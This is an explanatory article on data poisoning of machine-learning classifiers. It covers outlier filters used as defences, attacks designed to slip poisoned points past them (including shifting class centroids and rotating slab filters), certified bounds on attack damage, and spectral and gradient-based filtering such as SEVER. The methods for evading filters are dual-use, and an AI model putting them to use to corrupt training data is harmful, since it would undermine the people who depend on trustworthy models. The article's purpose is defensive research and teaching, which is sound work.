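# Outlier Filters Against Data Poisoning, and the Attacks Built to Pass Them

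## How outlier filters clean training data, and why poisoning is a different problem

An outlier filter scores every point in a set of training data for how unusual it is and discards the points that score above a threshold, before anyone trains a model on the rest. Engineers use such filters to remove typing errors, readings from broken sensors and similar junk. Security researchers have also proposed them as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to make the trained model fail in a way the attacker wants. This defence is usually called data sanitization, a term that *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) traces to a 2008 paper by Cretu and colleagues. Many systems train on product reviews, emails or other material from the public, and an attacker may need only a user account to contribute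 some.

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. The training data are pairs (x, y), where x is a list of numbers describing the input (for an email, perhaps how often each word occurs) and y is the label, +1 or −1 when there are two classes. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how bad the answer of a model with parameters θ is on one example. The training loss is the average over all the examples, usually with a penalty on large parameters, and training searches for parameters that make it small. Test error is the share of separate test examples that the model gets wrong.

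Linear classifiers are often trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x). The loss is zero when an example is on the correct side of the model's boundary by a large enough margin, and it rises linearly and without limit as the example moves towards the wrong side and beyond. Attackers can exploit this because one extreme example can outweigh a great many ordinary ones. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) notes that a single poisoned point can in some cases change an unprotected model arbitrarily. Some kind of filter is therefore close to necessary, though how much protection it provides is disputed.

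### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can do

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's average error, much as a denial-of-service attack aims to make a website unusable for everyone. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen inputs while leaving the average error nearly unchanged. For example, a spammer might want a spam classifier to let the spammer's own emails through and treat all other mail normally. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a bright sticker on a photographed object. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and later includes it in inputs to the trained model.

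How easily an attack is detected depends on its goal. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, observes that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because they lower accuracy, but targeted attacks and backdoors mostly do not. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean data using verified examples, explains that a targeted attack may affect only one input, and that clean test data do not contain the backdoor's trigger. A developer who checks only average accuracy would therefore accept a model poisoned in either of these ways.

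The poisoning rate ε limits how many points the attacker can add, as a fraction of the number of clean points. At ε = 3%, an attacker can add 124 emails to a training set of 4,137 clean ones. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add points but not change existing ones, reasoning that systems take in new data all the time, whereas altering stored data would require a break-in. Other threat models are looser. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for instance, includes attackers who replace training points.

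An attacker who can add data to a training set doesn't necessarily control its labels. In malware detection, NIST's example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process supply the label. A clean-label attack uses only poisoned points that carry the label a human expert would give them, whereas a label-flip attack changes only the labels. Koh and colleagues point out that clean-label points can fool an expert and still be statistical outliers, which a filter could catch. Conversely, a list of word counts may score as ordinary even though no grammatical sentence could produce it.

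Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box when the attacker knows next to nothing, and grey-box in between. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how an attacker without access to the real model can train a substitute and craft poison against that. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. The two studies by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang assume a strong attacker who knows both the clean training data and the defender's whole procedure, and Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the test set too.

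Steinhardt and colleagues deliberately assume a strong attacker who knows the defence. They argue that security should not rely on secrecy, and that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who knows the data and the model but not which defence is in place, and who tries to be inconspicuous. Failing against this weaker attacker is a more serious flaw in a filter than failing only against one who knows how the filter works.

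### The procedure and the five standard scores

Koh and colleagues set the defender's procedure out in four steps.

1. Fit the detector. The defender computes from the training data whatever the score requires, such as the average of each class.
2. Score each point with a function s(x, y), where a higher value means a more unusual point.
3. Discard the points whose scores exceed a threshold.
4. Train the model on what remains.

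The filter's feasible set contains every possible point it would let through, whether or not that point occurs in the data, so it defines where an attacker can place poisoned points without having them removed. Defenders often set the threshold to remove a fixed share of the data. Koh and colleagues discard the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and Steinhardt and colleagues give 30% as an example. Such a threshold removes the same share from a clean dataset, so the removal of a point is not evidence of an attack.

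The detectors differ in how they score each point. Koh and colleagues chose five to span a broad range of approaches. In the formulas, μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids (averages) of the two classes, and μ(y) is the centroid of the class given by the point's label.

The **L2** score is the straight-line distance from a point to the centroid of its class:

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ(y)‖

The filter that Steinhardt and colleagues call the sphere defence keeps only the points inside a ball around their class centroid. It treats all directions alike, including those that don't help tell the classes apart.

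The **slab** score counts only displacement along the line that joins the two centroids:

s(x, y) = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ(y))|

The product also includes the length of that line, but this is the same for every point, so the threshold can account for it. The feasible set for each class is a slab, the space between two parallel planes. A point can lie any distance from the line and still score zero, so Steinhardt and colleagues combine the slab with the sphere.

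The **loss** score starts from a model θ₀ that the defender trains on the full, unfiltered data, and measures how badly that model fits the point:

s(x, y) = ℓ(θ₀; x, y)

For a linear classifier, this is similar to the slab, except that the relevant direction is learned in training rather than computed from the centroids.

The **SVD** score rests on the assumption that clean data lie near a space of far fewer dimensions than the number of features. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, finds the main directions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, the score is the length of whatever part of the point they leave out:

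s(x, y) = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

Koh and colleagues keep the smallest number of directions that leaves about 5% of the data, measured by squared singular values, unaccounted for.

The **k-NN** (k nearest neighbours) score of a point is its distance to the k-th closest other point in the training set. Koh and colleagues use k = 5, so it takes a larger group of stray points to get low scores and look normal than with k = 1, where two side by side would be enough.

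### A misplaced decimal

These filters are good at handling cases like the following. Suppose a sensor has produced 100 correct readings, evenly spaced from 0.05 to 9.95, and a clerk enters one more reading, 5.0, as 50. All the readings belong to one class, so the centroid is their average.

With the error included, the average is 5.45. Under the centroid rule, the bad reading scores 44.55 and the highest score among the good readings is 5.40. The gap is wider under the fifth-nearest-neighbour rule, where the bad reading scores 40.45 and no other reading scores above 0.5. A threshold almost anywhere between those values removes only the error.

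If the defender instead discards a flat 5%, the filter removes five readings, four of them sound. The centroid rule takes all four from the bottom of the range, because the error has raised the average and made low readings look remote. The remaining readings average 5.20, compared with the true figure of 5.00. The neighbour rule removes two sound readings from each end and recovers the 5.00. So even an innocent error affects a filter fitted to contaminated data, though here the effect is slight and the filter is still clearly useful.

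### Accidents and choices

Using outlier filters against poisoning assumes that an attacker must place points somewhere unusual to do damage. The assumption is reasonable, because poison that resembles clean data should pull the model in the same direction as the clean data and so change it little. NIST likewise says that sanitization methods rely on poisoned samples typically differing from regular ones. But this is an assumption about which attacks are possible, so it can't be tested by measuring how well filters catch accidental errors such as misplaced decimals. It would fail on a given dataset if a small set of points could all pass the filter and still raise test error a great deal.

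A filter's success against accidental outliers is poor evidence that it will stop poisoning, because accidental outliers don't depend on the filter. *A survey of outlier detection methodologies* (Hodge and Austin, 2004) lists mechanical faults, human error, instrument error and natural deviation among the sources of outliers. A clerk, for example, is equally likely to mistype a value whether the filter's threshold is 6 or 60. A defender can therefore measure the share of past errors the filter caught and expect about the same rate next year, as long as the source of the errors stays the same.

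An attacker breaks that inference by studying the filter before choosing the points. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar's survey *Anomaly Detection* (2009) lists this among the field's hard problems: malicious adversaries adapt to make their anomalous observations appear normal. A filter's catch rate on past attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle the next one. Koh and colleagues likewise argue that detectors trained on known outliers suit natural noise better than adversaries, because future poison may not resemble earlier poison.

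An attacker can also arrange points so that each makes the others look ordinary, whereas accidental errors tend to be unrelated, so each one stands out. In the sensor example, six false entries with the value 50 would each have a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero. A miscalibrated instrument can also produce hundreds of matching errors, which the neighbour rule would miss too, but an attacker searches for the values that do the most harm.

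An attacker who may add three readings to the 100 sound ones (ε = 3%) can raise the average with three false readings of 9.0. Each scores 3.88 under the centroid rule, well below the sound readings at the edges, and 0.15 under the neighbour rule, half the score of a typical sound reading, so neither rule discards them. Before filtering, they raise the average to 5.12. The centroid rule then discards five points, four of them low and genuine, which raises the average to 5.27, slightly increasing the attack's effect.

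On a ten-point scale, 0.27 is small. Three readings between 0 and 10 could have moved the unfiltered average by at most 0.15. The defender's reasoning holds up fairly well when each point is a single number. But a text classifier may have tens of thousands of numbers per point, one for each word, which gives an attacker far more directions in which to push without leaving the feasible set.

### Fixed and data-dependent filters

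In both sensor examples, the defender computed the centroid from data that included the bad points. Steinhardt and colleagues make a basic distinction between data-dependent filters, which the defender fits on the same poisoned data they are meant to clean, and fixed filters, whose rules the poisoned data cannot influence. Their example of a fixed filter for text throws out any document that uses words outside a licensed list.

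All five scores above are data-dependent in ordinary use, but to different degrees. Class centroids are averages over thousands of points, so a few per cent of poison within the filter's reach can shift them only so far. The k-NN score depends on a few nearby points, so poison can change it more easily. A larger share of poison can move the centroids further. Steinhardt and colleagues describe an attack that shifts one centroid, which rotates the line between the two and the slab with it. The attacker can then place points well outside the region that the clean data alone would have allowed.

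One defense is to fit the filter on trusted data, meaning data known to be free of poison. The attacker then cannot change the filter's rule without reaching the trusted set. Recent work on backdoors often assumes that the defender has such data. *SCR* (2026), for example, gives the defender a small set of labelled clean reference samples but no knowledge of the trigger, the poisoning rate or whether there is any poison. Koh and colleagues had reservations about trusted data in general, because a defender with plenty of it could train on that alone, while a small set may lead the filter to reject good data that look unfamiliar. A clean-label attack that gets past the human curators would also corrupt the trusted set itself.

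The extreme case is an oracle filter, whose rule uses the true distribution of clean data, including the exact centroids. Nobody can build one, because the true distribution is unknown. Steinhardt and colleagues study oracle filters as the starting point for a bound on the worst loss that any attack can cause. If an attacker can poison a dataset despite an oracle filter, the dataset's owner has good reason to worry about every filter that has to estimate the centroids from the data.

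## Certified bounds on the damage a filter lets through

A filter's success against past attacks is weak evidence that it will stop the next one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore set out to compute a certificate, an upper bound on the harm that any attack within a stated budget can do. Their method applies to a defender who filters the data and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The budget lets the attacker add εn poisoned points to n clean ones, and the basic version of the method covers fixed filters.

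### Deriving the bound

The defender cares about test loss, the model's average loss on new clean examples. Finding its worst case directly would mean training a model for every possible set of poisoned points. Steinhardt and colleagues instead replace the worst-case loss in four steps, each time with a quantity that is about equal or larger, until they reach one that a computer can calculate.

1. Replace test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. The two are close if the dataset is large and the model has not overfitted, meaning that it has not learned quirks of the training examples that new examples won't share.
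2. Add the loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter. A loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. Assume that the filter does not remove clean points that matter. The defender then trains on exactly the data in the sum, so the trained model is the one that makes the sum smallest.
4. Let the attacker choose the poison after seeing the model, instead of before.

After the third step, the worst case is what the paper calls the minimax loss:

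M = max over poisoned sets in the feasible set, of min over θ, of (total loss of θ on clean and poisoned data) / n

The attacker moves first here, and the defender responds by training. The fourth step swaps the maximum and the minimum. An attacker who already knows the model can do at least as much damage as one who has to guess, so the swap gives a number no smaller than M. It also makes the attacker's best choice simple. Against a known model, the way to cause the most loss with εn points is to put them all at the single feasible point where the loss is highest. The result is

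U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ at any point in the feasible set)

U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every choice of θ, so the defender can look for the θ that minimizes U(θ). With the hinge loss, the bound also limits the error rate, because a misclassified example has a loss of at least 1. An average loss of 0.09 therefore means the model gets at most 9% of examples wrong.

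Two invented cases show how much the bound U depends on the feasible set. In the first, a model has an average clean loss of 0.03, and the feasible set is so tight that no point in it has a loss above 0.2. With ε = 0.3, U = 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. In the second, the clean loss is 0.30, and a loose feasible set contains a point with a loss of 10. With ε = 0.03, U = 0.30 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.60. The poison adds 0.30 to the bound in the second case, five times the 0.06 it adds in the first, even though the second attacker has a tenth as much of it.

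A 60% limit on error is worthless with two balanced classes, since random guessing gets only 50% wrong. A different θ might give a tighter limit. For example, a model with smaller parameters might have a clean loss of 0.40 and a worst loss of 4, which gives U = 0.52. That is still useless, but a high U means only that the certificate can't rule out a damaging attack, not that one exists.

### One procedure for the bound and the attack

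Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U with an online learning algorithm, which improves a model a little at a time as points arrive. In each round, the algorithm finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model and adds it to a list. It then calculates U for the current model and keeps the lowest value so far. Finally, it adjusts the model slightly to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss at the new point.

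After εn rounds, the list contains as many points as the attacker may add. The lowest value of U, written U*, is the certificate, and the list is a candidate attack. If the defender trains on the clean data plus this attack, the resulting loss can't be higher than M, because M is the worst case over all attacks. This gives a bound on each side:

loss under the candidate attack ≤ M ≤ U*

A small gap between the two ends means the attack is nearly as strong as any attack can be and U* is only slightly above M. A large gap could mean that a better attack exists, that U* is far above M, or both. The paper proves that the gap is no larger than the algorithm's average regret, which measures how much worse its successive models did than the best single model in hindsight. For a convex loss (one with no false minima for training to get stuck in), average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn)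 with a suitable step size, so the gap closes as the dataset grows.

This guarantee applies to M, which includes the loss on the poisoned points. If the trained model fits the clean data well but has a high loss on the poisoned points, M can be large even though the attack has done little harm. The second step of the derivation is then loose, and only an experiment can show how much test error rises.

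### Results with oracle filters

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested the sphere and slab filters together, with both built around the true class centroids, on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s, each with 784 pixel values. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from the Inception-v3 network.

With 30% poison (about 3,900 extra points for MNIST-1-7 and 540 for Dogfish), the certificates limited error to 7% and 10%, respectively. No attack the researchers ran pushed test error above 4%. Their own attack was the strongest, and on MNIST-1-7 it put most of its points close to one spot on the edge of the feasible set. Adding copies of clean points with flipped labels was too weak, and an attack that adjusted the poison by gradient descent seemed to get stuck.

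Text was harder to defend. The features record which words occur in a document, so their values must be whole numbers, which makes the search for the worst feasible point much slower. The researchers dropped this requirement when computing the bound, which remains valid because the change only gives the attacker more options. They kept it when constructing the attack and had to use approximate solutions. The gap between bound and attack was therefore wide on both text datasets, the Enron spam emails and the IMDB film reviews.

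The IMDB attack still raised test error from 12% to 23% by adding 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 existing ones, or 3%. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% on the same dataset with the same amount of poison, against a different set of filters. The filter in the earlier experiment already had the exact centroids, so better estimates would not have helped. The attack succeeded because the feasible set contained very harmful points.

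### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features and how many of them are irrelevant. IMDB has 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is favourable. The irrelevant words make the feasible set bigger without moving the two classes further apart.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each of d features varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean point then lies about √d from its centroid, because small deviations in all the features add up. A sphere that keeps typical points therefore needs a radius of about 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000. A clean point's distance from the centroid is spread over many unrelated directions, but an attacker can place a point the full radius away in the direction that most affects the classifier. If the centroids are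 4 apart in both cases, that radius is 2.5 times the distance between them with 100 features and 25 times with 10,000. The slab doesn't solve this, because it restricts movement only along the line between the centroids, and the classifier may also be sensitive to other directions.

The number of features alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a dataset is. Dogfish has more features than MNIST-1-7 and still resisted the attacks, presumably because Inception-v3 features separate dogs from fish well. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this more systematically in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They measured three properties along the direction the clean classifier uses to separate the classes: the distance between the class averages, the spread within each class, and the width of the region where the attacker may place points.

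The optimal attack is known for a simple case with one feature and two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread. The attacker only needs to place mislabeled points at the two ends of the permitted range. If the range is wide enough, these points reverse the classifier's labels, which turns an error rate of 2% into 98%. Reversal is difficult when the classes are well separated, because the reversed classifier has a very high loss on the clean data. If the attacker can't reverse the classifier, the poison can only shift the boundary between the classes.

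For general data, Suya and colleagues prove a bound on the error under optimal poisoning. It is the clean model's average loss plus ε times a loss that grows with the width of the permitted region. This has the same form as U, with the parameters fixed at those of the clean model. They then ran the best known attacks with 3% poison on linear classifiers without any filter. The results for the hinge loss were:

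| Dataset | Error without poison (%) | Increase with poison (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

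High accuracy on clean data doesn't show that a classifier is safe from poisoning. Filtered Enron is the Enron spam dataset without the 3% of emails closest to the classifier's boundary. The clean classifier is almost perfect on it, but 3% poison raises the error by 33 percentage points. On Adult, a set of census records, the error rate is high even without poison, and poison barely changes it.

The two ratios in the table track vulnerability well, but the evidence comes from seven datasets and known attacks, which may not be the strongest possible. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios only from test points that the clean model classified correctly. When they used all the test points, the ratios no longer tracked the increase in error for the Adult dataset. They describe the relationship as a correlation and say that the ratios can't predict the size of the damage.

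Their test of a filter supports that caution. On Enron, a combined sphere and slab filter raised the ratio of separation to permitted width from 0.01 to 0.11. Yet poison still raised error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filter, so filtering reduced the increase in error by only about a fifth.

Better features may help more than a tighter filter. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from progressively better image networks. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage from poison fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. The defender in this experiment needs an unpoisoned feature network and some clean samples to set the permitted range.

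### When the poison moves the filter

Steinhardt and colleagues then repeated the image experiments with centroids computed from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, their attack raised test error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, although the oracle version of the same filter had a certified limit of 7%. On Dogfish, error rose from 1% to 22%.

A simple calculation helps explain the size of the change. Suppose the two classes are the same size and the attacker puts all the poison at one point in one class. With ε = 30%, the poison makes up 37.5% of that class (0.3 / 0.8), so the class centroid moves 37.5% of the way towards it. A sphere of fixed radius around the new centroid then admits poison 1.6 times as far from the true centroid as before. With ε = 5%, the poison makes up only about 9% of the class, and this distance grows by a factor of 1.1.

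The slab is affected more, because it rotates when a centroid moves. In the MNIST-1-7 attack, this rotation let the attacker place almost all the poison far beyond the opposite class's centroid, and the sphere was too loose to stop it.

The mathematical result is also weaker in this setting, because the feasible set depends on the whole poisoned dataset and putting every point in one place may no longer be optimal. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four locations are enough, two in each class. In each class, the poison at one location has a positive hinge loss and affects the classifier directly, while the poison at the other has zero loss and can affect the result only by moving the centroid. For any division of the poison among the four locations, a standard optimisation method finds the most damaging positions.

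The researchers chose the divisions at random and kept the most harmful. A random search can miss the worst division, so the bound is approximate. The proof that the gap closes on large datasets no longer applies, because mixing two attacks that each pass the filter may produce one that does not.

The results are better with 5% poison or less. At these rates, the paper puts the maximum training loss on MNIST-1-7 at 0.12 and considers both image datasets safe. A defender could build this filter, unlike the oracle filter, but its guarantee is weaker than the one the oracle filter gives with six times as much poison.

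### Testing the assumptions

The first assumption, that test loss is close to clean training loss, is reasonable for large datasets and weaker for small ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify it with a standard theorem that limits the difference between the two. For n training examples, the limit shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but it grows with the size of the inputs and of the parameters the model may use. For Dogfish's 1,800 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is at least about 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the certificate. The theorem covers the worst case, and the measured error of at most 4% suggests that the real difference was much smaller, but a strict guarantee would have to include the theorem's limit.

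A strict filter might also remove unusual but valuable clean examples, such as rare kinds of legitimate email, and the bound doesn't include that loss. The harm looks small in the Enron test by Suya and colleagues, where filtering raised error without poison from 2.9% to 3.2%. But that error is an average, and a rare category could lose most of its examples without changing it much.

The calculation also needs a clean dataset, which the operator of a deployed system presumably lacks. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to compare defences on known datasets at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. Vulnerability varies so much from one dataset to another that a certificate for MNIST-1-7 is of little use to someone who runs a spam filter.

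The bounds assume a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. The third step of the derivation assumes that training finds the model with the lowest possible loss on the data it receives. Training can do this for a linear classifier with hinge loss, but a neural network's loss has many local minima, and an attacker might choose poison that leads training into a bad one. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their procedure might still produce useful attacks on such models, but that its upper bounds would no longer be valid.

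### An average does not protect a chosen input

Even if every assumption holds, the certificate limits only the average loss. Suppose a model has a certified limit of 7% and is run on 10,000 new inputs. It could get 700 of them wrong without violating the certificate, and the bound doesn't prevent an attacker from choosing which 700. Most targeted attacks need far fewer errors. If an attacker raises the loss on a single input from 0 to 2, the average over 10,000 inputs rises by 0.0002.

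*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the model approves their loan. For this kind of attack, the defender needs a certificate for each prediction.

### Certificates for neural-network training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) provides such certificates without requiring a convex loss. Neural networks learn through many small updates, each based on a batch of examples. Throughout these updates, the method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, wide enough to contain any value the parameter could have reached under any permitted attack.

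The two limits start out equal because the attacker can't influence the initial parameters. At each update, the method calculates how far the worst permitted changes to the batch could push each parameter, and widens the limits accordingly. After training, a defender can check an individual input, such as the loan applicant's file. If every set of parameters within the limits gives the same answer for that input, no permitted attack could have changed the answer.

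The limits are often much too wide. The method assumes the worst attack on each parameter separately. No real attack could reach all these extremes at once, because the examples that most harm one parameter are unlikely to be the ones that most harm another. The excess width builds up over the updates. In a small test with 128 training points and one flipped label, the fast version of the method took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation over the whole training run took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15.3.

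Sosnin and colleagues also applied the fast version to a network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They trained only its final layer on new data, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a possibly poisoned source. When an attacker could change the labels of about 600 scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before this training, so the defender could no longer guarantee that the new data had helped. Slight changes to the image features of about 500 scans were enough to push it below that level. In a separate test on household electricity data, wider and deeper networks generally had weaker guarantees.

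On handwritten digits with flipped labels, voting among 3,000 separately trained models gave consistently stronger guarantees than the new method, but took about 20 hours instead of seconds.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the looseness by writing the attack, every training update and the final test as one optimisation problem. As with the algorithm for U, the damage from any attack the solver finds is a lower bound on the worst case, its running upper bound is a certificate, and the answer is exact when the two meet. Even on a dataset of only 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. The older, looser methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on the same small problems. All the models in the experiments were linear, though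 the formulation also covers neural networks.

Both methods also fix the initial parameters and the order of the training examples, so each certificate applies to only one training run, and a run with a different random seed needs its own certificate. The attackers they consider alter or replace existing examples, while the attacker in the bound on U adds new ones, so the poisoning rates aren't directly comparable.

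*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates for models that learn from a continuous stream of data while the attacker adapts to them. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies against backdoors using measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Backdoors are harder to certify against because the attacker also changes the input at test time. In the retinal-scan experiment by Sosnin and colleagues, test-time changes as small as 0.009 brought guaranteed accuracy below 50% even with no poisoned training data.

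The experiments for *Abstract Gradient Training* and the exact method don't use outlier filters. In principle, the exact method could include a fixed filter. It already requires replacement points to lie within a bounded region, and a sphere or slab around fixed centroids is simple enough to write in the form the solver needs. A data-dependent filter would be harder to include, because the solver would also have to track how each poisoned point moves the centroids and changes which clean points the filter removes.

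## What no filter can detect, and what robust statistics can guarantee

The certificates above apply to particular filters and training methods. A more basic limit applies to every procedure that works from the data alone, because an attacker can sometimes poison two different clean datasets so that they become identical.

### When two explanations fit the same data

Suppose a product has 100 reviews, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable, and the shop knows that an attacker wrote three of them. Perhaps 50 real customers liked the product, 47 disliked it, and a rival added three complaints. Or perhaps 47 liked it, 50 disliked it, and the manufacturer added three favourable reviews. The real majority differs between the two cases, but the shop has the same 100 reviews in both. Any filter will therefore give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

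Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give a general version of this argument. Let P and Q be two distributions that the clean data might have. Let ε be the poisoned share of all the data, as is usual in robust statistics, rather than poisoned points divided by clean ones. The attacker looks for two poison distributions, N₁ and N₂, that make the mixtures equal:

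(1 − ε)P + εN₁ = (1 − ε)Q + εN₂

If the clean data follow P, the attacker adds the kinds of points that are more common under Q, and vice versa. How much poison this takes depends on the total variation distance TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. The poison has to make up a difference of (1 − ε) × TV(P, Q), so the attack is possible whenever

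TV(P, Q) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

The reviews are exactly at this limit. The favourable share of real reviews is 50/97 in one case and 47/97 in the other, a difference of 3/97, or 0.03/0.97.

For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to 0.03/0.97 gives δ ≈ 0.08. With 3% poison, an attacker can therefore make two datasets identical even though their true means differ by 0.08 standard deviations. A defender who picks the midpoint is wrong by about 0.04 standard deviations, and no other choice has a smaller worst-case error. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this error if the attacker's share stays the same.

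The unavoidable error is larger when the defender knows less about the clean data. Suppose 97 of 100 readings are 0 and three are 5. If the three high readings are poison, the true mean is 0. If they are rare but real events and the attacker added three of the zeros, the true mean is about 0.15. The gap between these means is nearly twice the gap for the bell curves, although the readings have a standard deviation below 1 in both cases. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the unavoidable error is of order ε for bell-shaped data, but of order σ√ε if the defender knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction.

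Information from outside the dataset can settle such cases. For example, the shop could check which reviewers bought the product. Without such information, a better scoring rule can't help.

### Why distance filters do worse than they have to

An error of 0.04 standard deviations would rarely matter, and it doesn't grow with the number of features, because the total variation distance between two spherical Gaussians with the same variance depends only on how far apart their centres are. But when there are many features, many filters allow errors far larger than this minimum.

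With 10,000 independent features, each with variance 1, clean points lie about 100 from the centre, so a distance filter has to accept points that far out. If an attacker puts 3% of the data at one spot 100 from the centre, every poisoned point passes and the mean moves by 0.03 × 100 = 3, about 75 times the unavoidable error.

Replacing the mean with the median of each feature doesn't solve the problem. For a single bell-shaped feature, 3% poison can move the median by at most 0.04 standard deviations, which matches the best possible result. But suppose the attacker puts the poison at the point where every feature equals 1, which is also exactly 100 from the centre. The poison then moves each of the 10,000 medians by about 0.04, and together these shifts move the estimate by 3.9, more than the poison would move the mean. The Tukey median, which generalises the median by taking every direction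 into account, avoids this error, but Diakonikolas and Kane note that computing it is intractable in general.

### Spectral filtering

The poison at distance 100 is unusual in another way. In any single direction, a clean point is rarely more than 4 from the centre, but the poisoned points are all 100 away in the same direction. If a share ε of the data sits at distance a in one direction, the variance in that direction is

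(1 − ε) × 1 + ε(1 − ε) × a²

With ε = 0.03 and a = 100, the variance is about 292, compared with 1 for clean data. A spectral filter checks for this excess variance, which the attacker can reduce only by doing less damage. Moving the mean by 1 instead of 3 gives a variance of about 33, and moving it by 0.1 gives 1.3.

Poisoned points scattered in random directions wouldn't produce a large variance in any direction, so a filter might have no way to recognise them. But they would do little harm, because their effects on the mean would mostly cancel out. With 3,000 such points among 100,000, the mean would move by only about 0.05. The defender therefore only has to find poison that pulls the mean in a consistent direction.

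Diakonikolas and Kane, with four co-authors, published the filter in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the mean of the remaining points and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point is from the mean in that direction alone.
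4. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a bell curve would produce, remove those points and start again.

In the example, the poison has moved the mean to 3. Along the suspicious direction, the poisoned points are 97 from the mean and almost all the clean points are within 8 of it, so one pass removes the poison. If an attacker instead divided the poison among ten perpendicular directions, the mean would move by 0.95, the variance in each direction would be about 31, and the filter might need several passes.

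In harder cases, the filter also removes some clean points. The proof requires only that at least two-thirds of the points removed in each pass are poisoned, so that the data get cleaner. A randomised version removes points with a probability that depends on their squared distance in the suspicious direction, and it needs weaker assumptions about the clean data.

If the clean data have a known covariance and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the final error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε). If the defender knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε. Neither bound depends on the number of features. For ε = 3% and σ = 1, the bounds are 0.06 and 0.17 times their constants, compared with a shift of 3 under the distance filter. Both bounds hold even if the attacker inspects the clean data and replaces points instead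 of adding them.

They require a lot of data. With d features, the number of points must be at least proportional to d/ε² for the stronger guarantee and roughly to d/ε for the weaker one. In the example, those expressions are about 11 million and 330,000. With fewer points, clean data can show a large variance in some direction by chance. For 100,000 clean points with 10,000 features, random-matrix theory predicts a largest variance of about 1.7, so a filter that kept removing points until the largest variance fell to 1.1 would throw away good data.

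### SEVER

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends spectral filtering from estimating means to training models. Its algorithm, SEVER, examines gradients instead of data points. An example's gradient has one number for each model parameter, showing how the loss on that example would change if the parameter increased slightly. Training adjusts the parameters until the average gradient is close to zero. Poison can change the result only by changing this average, so harmful poisoned points should have large gradients that point in similar directions.

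SEVER trains a model in the usual way. It then computes every example's gradient, subtracts the average, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The algorithm removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains the model, and repeats.

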